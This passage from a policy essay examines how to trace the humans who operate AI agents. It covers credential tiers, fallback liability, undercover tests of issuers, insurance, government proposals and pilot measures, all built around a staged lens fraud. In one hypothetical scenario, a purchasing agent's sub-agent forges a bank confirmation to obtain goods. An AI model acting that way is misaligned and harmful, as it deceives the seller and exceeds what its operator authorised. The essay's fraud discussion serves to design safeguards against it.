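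The check could combine several kinds of evidence. The issuer might call without warning and ask the applicant to pause the agent or change its spending limit. A straw principal who had handed over the password would struggle to do this alone but could manage with the fraudster on another phone, so payments and logins are probably better evidence. If a student's agent runs from computers in another country on an account that someone else pays for, the issuer should ask why.

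Some operators will have good reasons not to name a controlling human. A listed company, for example, may have thousands of shareholders and no controller. Open Ownership advises that exempt companies should still file a declaration stating why they are exempt. An agent register could require the same, so that an investigator can tell a lawful exemption from a missing name.

An agency that runs agents for clients could register as a declared nominee and give the issuer its clients' names. Nobody who intends to deceive the issuer will do this, so the issuer also needs to look for operators with implausibly many agents. For example, it should question a student with 50 agents but not a retailer with 1,000. The issuer should compare the number of agents with the operator's staff, turnover and computing bills, and ask for an explanation before blocking anyone.

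Credentials could renew automatically every week, with a new control check once a year or after a warning sign, such as a new payment card or a sudden jump in the size of orders. An issuer that discovers fraud can cancel a credential before it expires. In the Chinese system, a service that checks credentials on every call will reject a cancelled one the next time the agent uses it.

### How much identification for which action?

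The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital and media regulator, IMDA, describes how the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests into risk tiers. Dayos considered how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier, which an agent handles without an engineer. The highest tier, with 10% of requests, includes security changes, which the agent doesn't handle.

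Dayos used its tiers to decide how much freedom to give an agent. The same questions could help a service decide how much identification to demand:

| Tier | Examples | What the agent must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading public web pages, asking for a price | Nothing |
| Middle | Prepaid purchases, ordinary bookings | A signature and a credential tied to a verified person or company |
| High | Goods worth over $1,000 that ship before payment clears, access to medical records | A credential backed by a control check and a fallback party |

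Arbel and colleagues suggest a similar light version of their proposal, which would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. They also mention driving, where an agent can injure strangers, and industries in which one side knows far more than the other.

A threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. A fraudster could order $900 worth of lenses from each of 45 shops and obtain $40,500 worth without a high-tier credential. To prevent this, issuers would have to add up each operator's unpaid orders across shops, so they would also learn more about what honest operators buy.

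Services also have to enforce the tiers. Foreign buyers of British property register when a purchase depends on it, but many then claim to have no beneficial owner. Arbel and colleagues would make businesses share liability if they don't check credentials, and would also punish people who present fraudulent ones.

### A party that answers when the trace fails

A trace can end at a student with no money, or at nobody. A fallback party would then have to pay the victim, up to a limit stated in the credential. The issuer is probably the best candidate, since it vouched for the operator and could have checked more carefully. With its own money at stake, it would also have a reason to look for straw principals.

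The issuer might have to pay if, 30 days after a lawful trace request, investigators had found nobody the victim could recover the money from. The issuer would then take over the victim's claim and could pursue the operator. The shop should bear part of the loss, perhaps the first 10%, or it would have little reason to question a suspicious order. With a 10% share, it would receive $36,000 for the lenses. Issuers would also have to watch for shops and operators that stage frauds together to collect the payment.

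Some victims never chose to deal with an agent and had no chance to ask for a credential. Car insurance offers one way to help them. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund could pay the owner of a computer network that an unregistered agent had damaged. Money would be a poor substitute for finding out who was responsible in a case like Scott Shambaugh's, where the harm was to his reputation.

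The 30 days would be of little use if those holding evidence could take months to answer. American telephone carriers have 24 hours to say where a suspicious call came from. An agent trace may reveal someone's name, so it needs more care. A vendor, host or issuer could have 24 hours to preserve its records and five working days to hand them over or give a legal reason for refusing. A court could review that reason. If three companies had to answer in turn, investigators would wait at most 15 working days unless one of them refused. These periods are guesses, and small hosting companies might find them hard to meet.

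### Undercover tests

A regulator can test whether issuers follow the rules by having people pose as customers, as researchers did with company formation agents. Some testers should use genuine identity documents to apply for a credential for an agent that someone else will obviously run, because an issuer that catches only forged passports will miss straw principals.

A regulator could find a careless issuer with few tests. An issuer that wrongly approves 10% of such applicants has about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of passing all 30 tests. One that wrongly approves 1% would pass all 30 about 74% of the time, so a clean result doesn't mean the issuer never fails.

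The tests should have consequences. A regulator could publish the results and suspend issuers that keep failing, since a fraudster needs only one bad issuer. The experiments with formation agents and banks measured how often firms broke the rules, but they did not examine whether repeated testing would have improved compliance.

### The lens fraud with a careless operator

Suppose the agent that orders the lenses belongs to a small equipment rental firm. The owner told it to get $40,000 worth of lenses as cheaply as possible and set no other limits. One of the agent's sub-agents forges the bank confirmation. The shop's software verifies the agent's high-tier credential, which the issuer renewed three days ago, and the shop ships the lenses before the money arrives.

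When no payment arrives, the shop reports the fraud, and investigators send the signed order to the issuer. Five working days later, the issuer names the firm and its owner. The delegation records contain her instruction, the main agent's plan and the sub-agent's forged document. The trace correctly ends at the owner, and the records support her claim that she never asked for a forgery. She still has the lenses and can return them or pay.

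An honest owner might have fixed the problem after one phone call from the shop. The scheme helps mainly by letting the shop bypass the agent, which may be answering the firm's emails, and by showing where things went wrong. It doesn't prevent the fraud, but a $5,000 limit on the agent's credential would have prevented it.

### The lens fraud with a straw principal abroad

Now suppose the fraudster has recruited a student in another country that takes part in the scheme.

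1. The student sets up a company and applies for a high-tier credential with a genuine passport. During the control check, the student pauses the agent when asked to, with the fraudster giving directions on another phone. The issuer approves the application.
2. The agent signs the order, and the shop ships the lenses.
3. After the shop reports the fraud, investigators contact the issuer. It preserves its records within a day and names the student within five working days.
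4. The police question the student, who knows the fraudster only as an account on a messaging app. The trace stops there.
5. The issuer cancels all the student's credentials. When the 30 days are up, it pays the shop $36,000.

The police can still investigate who paid the model vendor, which computers logged in and who collected the boxes from the freight depot. The depot may be the best lead, and the police would have had it without the scheme. With the scheme, the police also gain a witness, the shop recovers most of its money and the fraudster loses a recruit.

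That might not deter the fraudster. Judy promised the soldier in Singapore S$10,000, which is much less than the lenses are worth. An issuer could make straw principals less profitable by limiting each new person to $5,000 of unpaid orders until they had built a record. The fraudster would then need eight recruits to get the lenses, and paying them S$10,000 each would cost more than the lenses are worth. But the soldier never received any money, according to his lawyer, so a recruit may cost almost nothing. A patient fraudster could also pay for small orders until the limit rose.

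If the student's country didn't take part, nobody could enforce the deadline, and the trace might stop at an issuer that doesn't reply. The shop would do better to refuse such a credential for a high-stakes order, or to wait for the money.

### The main objections

Critics can fairly say that mostly honest people will register, but a scheme can still be useful if services turn unregistered agents away. Fraudsters then have to find straw principals or accept smaller frauds, and the scheme's success depends on how much money they lose by doing either. If straw principals remain cheap, the scheme would do little more than compensate victims, and honest operators would pay for that through higher fees.

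The log search that Chocron and colleagues propose can't reach operators who run their own models, but a shop can demand a credential wherever the agent's model runs. A self-hosted purchasing agent would need one to get $40,000 worth of lenses before paying. An agent that breaks into a network or publishes an insulting blog post needs nobody's approval, so self-hosted agents that cause those harms would largely escape tracing.

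Small operators would pay more per agent, because much of the cost of a check is fixed. If a control check costs $200 a year, a retailer with 1,000 agents pays 20 cents for each, while someone with one agent pays $200. Risk tiers would reduce this problem, since a person whose agent only reads web pages and makes prepaid purchases would need a much cheaper identity check or none. Issuers could also charge by the value of the orders they guarantee. A sole trader who needs credit from suppliers would still be at a disadvantage.

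The surveillance objection is the hardest to answer. He and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could see their design as "state legibility of the agent economy". Part of their reply is that linking is voluntary, but this is less convincing if services must refuse agents without credentials. They write that if registration became compulsory, people would need to reconsider whether the system is appropriate.

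A scheme can limit the danger without removing it. Arbel and colleagues compare credentials with payment cards, where the shop learns that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is. A paper by He and colleagues recommends that tracing powers expire by law unless legislators renew them. The law should also state the scheme's purpose narrowly. Open Ownership notes that a narrow purpose, such as fighting money laundering, makes broad access to the data harder to justify. The power to cancel credentials needs the same safeguards and a right of appeal, because a government could use it to shut down a critic's agents.

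### Deposits, insurance and liability for hosts

Victims who only want their money back may not need the operator's name. The operator could leave a deposit with a neutral company, which would pay the shop if the operator didn't. A $40,000 deposit would make the lens fraud pointless, because the fraudster would lose as much as he gained. If money costs the operator 5% a year, setting aside $40,000 for 30 days costs about $164.

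The company holding the deposit would have to reserve part of it for each order, or a fraudster could use the same $40,000 to order from ten shops at once. It would also have to settle disputes over faulty or late goods. Deposits suit purchases because both sides know the price in advance, but nobody knows how large a deposit would cover the damage an agent might do to a hospital's computers. They also favour operators with cash to spare.

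Compulsory insurance would spread the cost. If one insured agent in 10,000 causes a $40,000 loss each year, the expected cost is $4 per agent, before the insurer's expenses and profit. Insurers often refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing by their customers, so the law would have to make them pay the victim anyway and then recover the money from the operator. Identity checks would still be needed, but insurers would do them, and would have a strong reason to check carefully who was applying and how their agents had behaved.

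The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, submitted to a US government consultation, proposes that agents pass a behavioural safety check before deployment and that insurers take the result into account. The Box Commons, a trade association still being set up, promotes standards for agent credentials, so it has a stake in the proposal. Insurers would also need to know whether agents that pass such checks cause fewer losses.

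Governments could instead make the companies that host models liable for harm done by their customers' agents. If one account in 10,000 caused a $40,000 loss, the expected cost would again be $4 per account. A host known for not asking questions would attract more fraudsters, and if one account in 100 caused such a loss, its expected cost would rise to $400 per account. Liability would therefore give hosts a reason to check their customers, even without rules on how to do it. But hosts might also drop small or unusual customers, and a tiny host could go bankrupt before paying anyone. Victims of agents run on their operators' own computers would have no host to sue.

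For ordinary purchases, a sensible scheme could accept a deposit or insurance instead of checking who is in control. Neither would help much against an operator who wants to do harm and can afford to lose the money, such as a state-sponsored hacking group. In those cases, investigators still need to find out who is in control.

### What governments have proposed

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a project by the US standards agency NIST to show businesses how to apply existing identity standards to agents they run on their own networks. The project leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so it wouldn't cover the camera shop's problem. Booth and colleagues do ask how to tie an agent's action to a human's authorisation so that nobody can deny it afterwards. Any solution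 to the shop's problem would need that link.

The project is still at an early stage. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), calls it a potential project and says a draft description will follow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 responses and describes the project as planned.

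Singapore's guidance is also for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The organisation should keep all its agents in a central catalogue, record delegations clearly and not let a user give an agent more authority than the user has. These measures meet several of the requirements inside one company, but outsiders can't consult the catalogue and a fraudster has no reason to keep one.

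China plans to regulate AI agents according to risk. Three government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued guidelines in May 2026 (Yang, 2026, *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents*). High-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, filing requirements and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves (City News Service, *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*). The government also plans a national registration platform that gives agents digital IDs.

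Two proposals in the US Congress address different parts of the problem. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler responded to the Hugging Face breach with a bill on security standards for companies. The standards would cover how to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (IANS, 2026).

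Senator Mark Warner's draft, which CBS News described as a plan for a federal registry of trusted agents, goes further on identity. The Taiwanese business news outlet 商傳媒 reports in *美國參議員推AI代理人法案* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission would set security and identity standards and certify independent bodies to vet companies that provide agents. Every agent would have to be linked to the identity of its human operator. Online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers a month would have to let users choose at least one approved provider. The draft gives providers a reason to join, but the link between an agent and its operator is only as reliable as the check of the operator's identity.

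Estonia's proposal is closest to a public register of agents and the people behind them. A person could register an "agent code", and a shared register would link the code to that person so that the authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government first wanted to include companies and allow several agents per person. The government has since narrowed the plan to one agent per individual and will assess the results before going further. Experts warned that the register could create security risks and fail to achieve its aims.

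Starting with a small trial limits the damage if something goes wrong. But a trial that excluded companies and people with many agents would miss the cases that have caused ownership registers the most trouble. It could run smoothly and still reveal little about how well a full scheme would handle nominees.

### What a pilot should measure

A pilot needs incidents in which the organisers already know who operated the agent. They could stage 200 harmless frauds with volunteers and ask investigators, who aren't told who the operators are, to trace them. The frauds would be split into four groups of 50, in which the operator is careless but honest, a straw principal holds the credential, the agent runs on the operator's own computer, or the operator is abroad.

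| Measure | How to calculate it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that reach the real operator | Correct operators found, divided by all staged incidents | Leaving out incidents in which the agent had no credential |
| Time taken | Days from the victim's report to the operator's name | A good average that hides very slow cases |
| False attributions | Wrong people named, divided by all people named | Counting a straw principal as a success |
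| Cost per agent | All costs, including operators' time, divided by active agents | Large operators that hide the cost to small ones |

Suppose investigators name someone in 150 of the 200 cases and are right in 120. They have found the real operator in 60% of all cases, but 20% of the names are wrong. An organiser who reported only that 75% of traces produced a name would hide the most serious failure, since a wrongly named person may face the police or a lawsuit.

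The organisers should publish results for each group of 50, because the overall rate depends on how many straw principals they chose to include, and the real proportion is unknown. With 200 cases, chance could move a result of 60% by about 7 percentage points in either direction, and with 50 cases by about 14. A pilot of this size could reveal a large weakness but couldn't reliably rank two similar issuers.

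Staged frauds can't show whether real fraudsters change their behaviour. To find out, the organisers could recruit 400 online shops and randomly choose half to require credentials for high-stakes orders. They would then compare the two groups' fraud losses and the number of honest orders they turned away. If losses fell at the shops that required credentials and rose at the others, some fraudsters had probably moved to the shops that didn't check.

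The pilot should also count people who tried to register and gave up, because a low cost per agent would mean less if the operators who found registration most expensive had dropped out. He and colleagues intend to report what made it hardest for people to link their agents, including any difficulties their own design caused.
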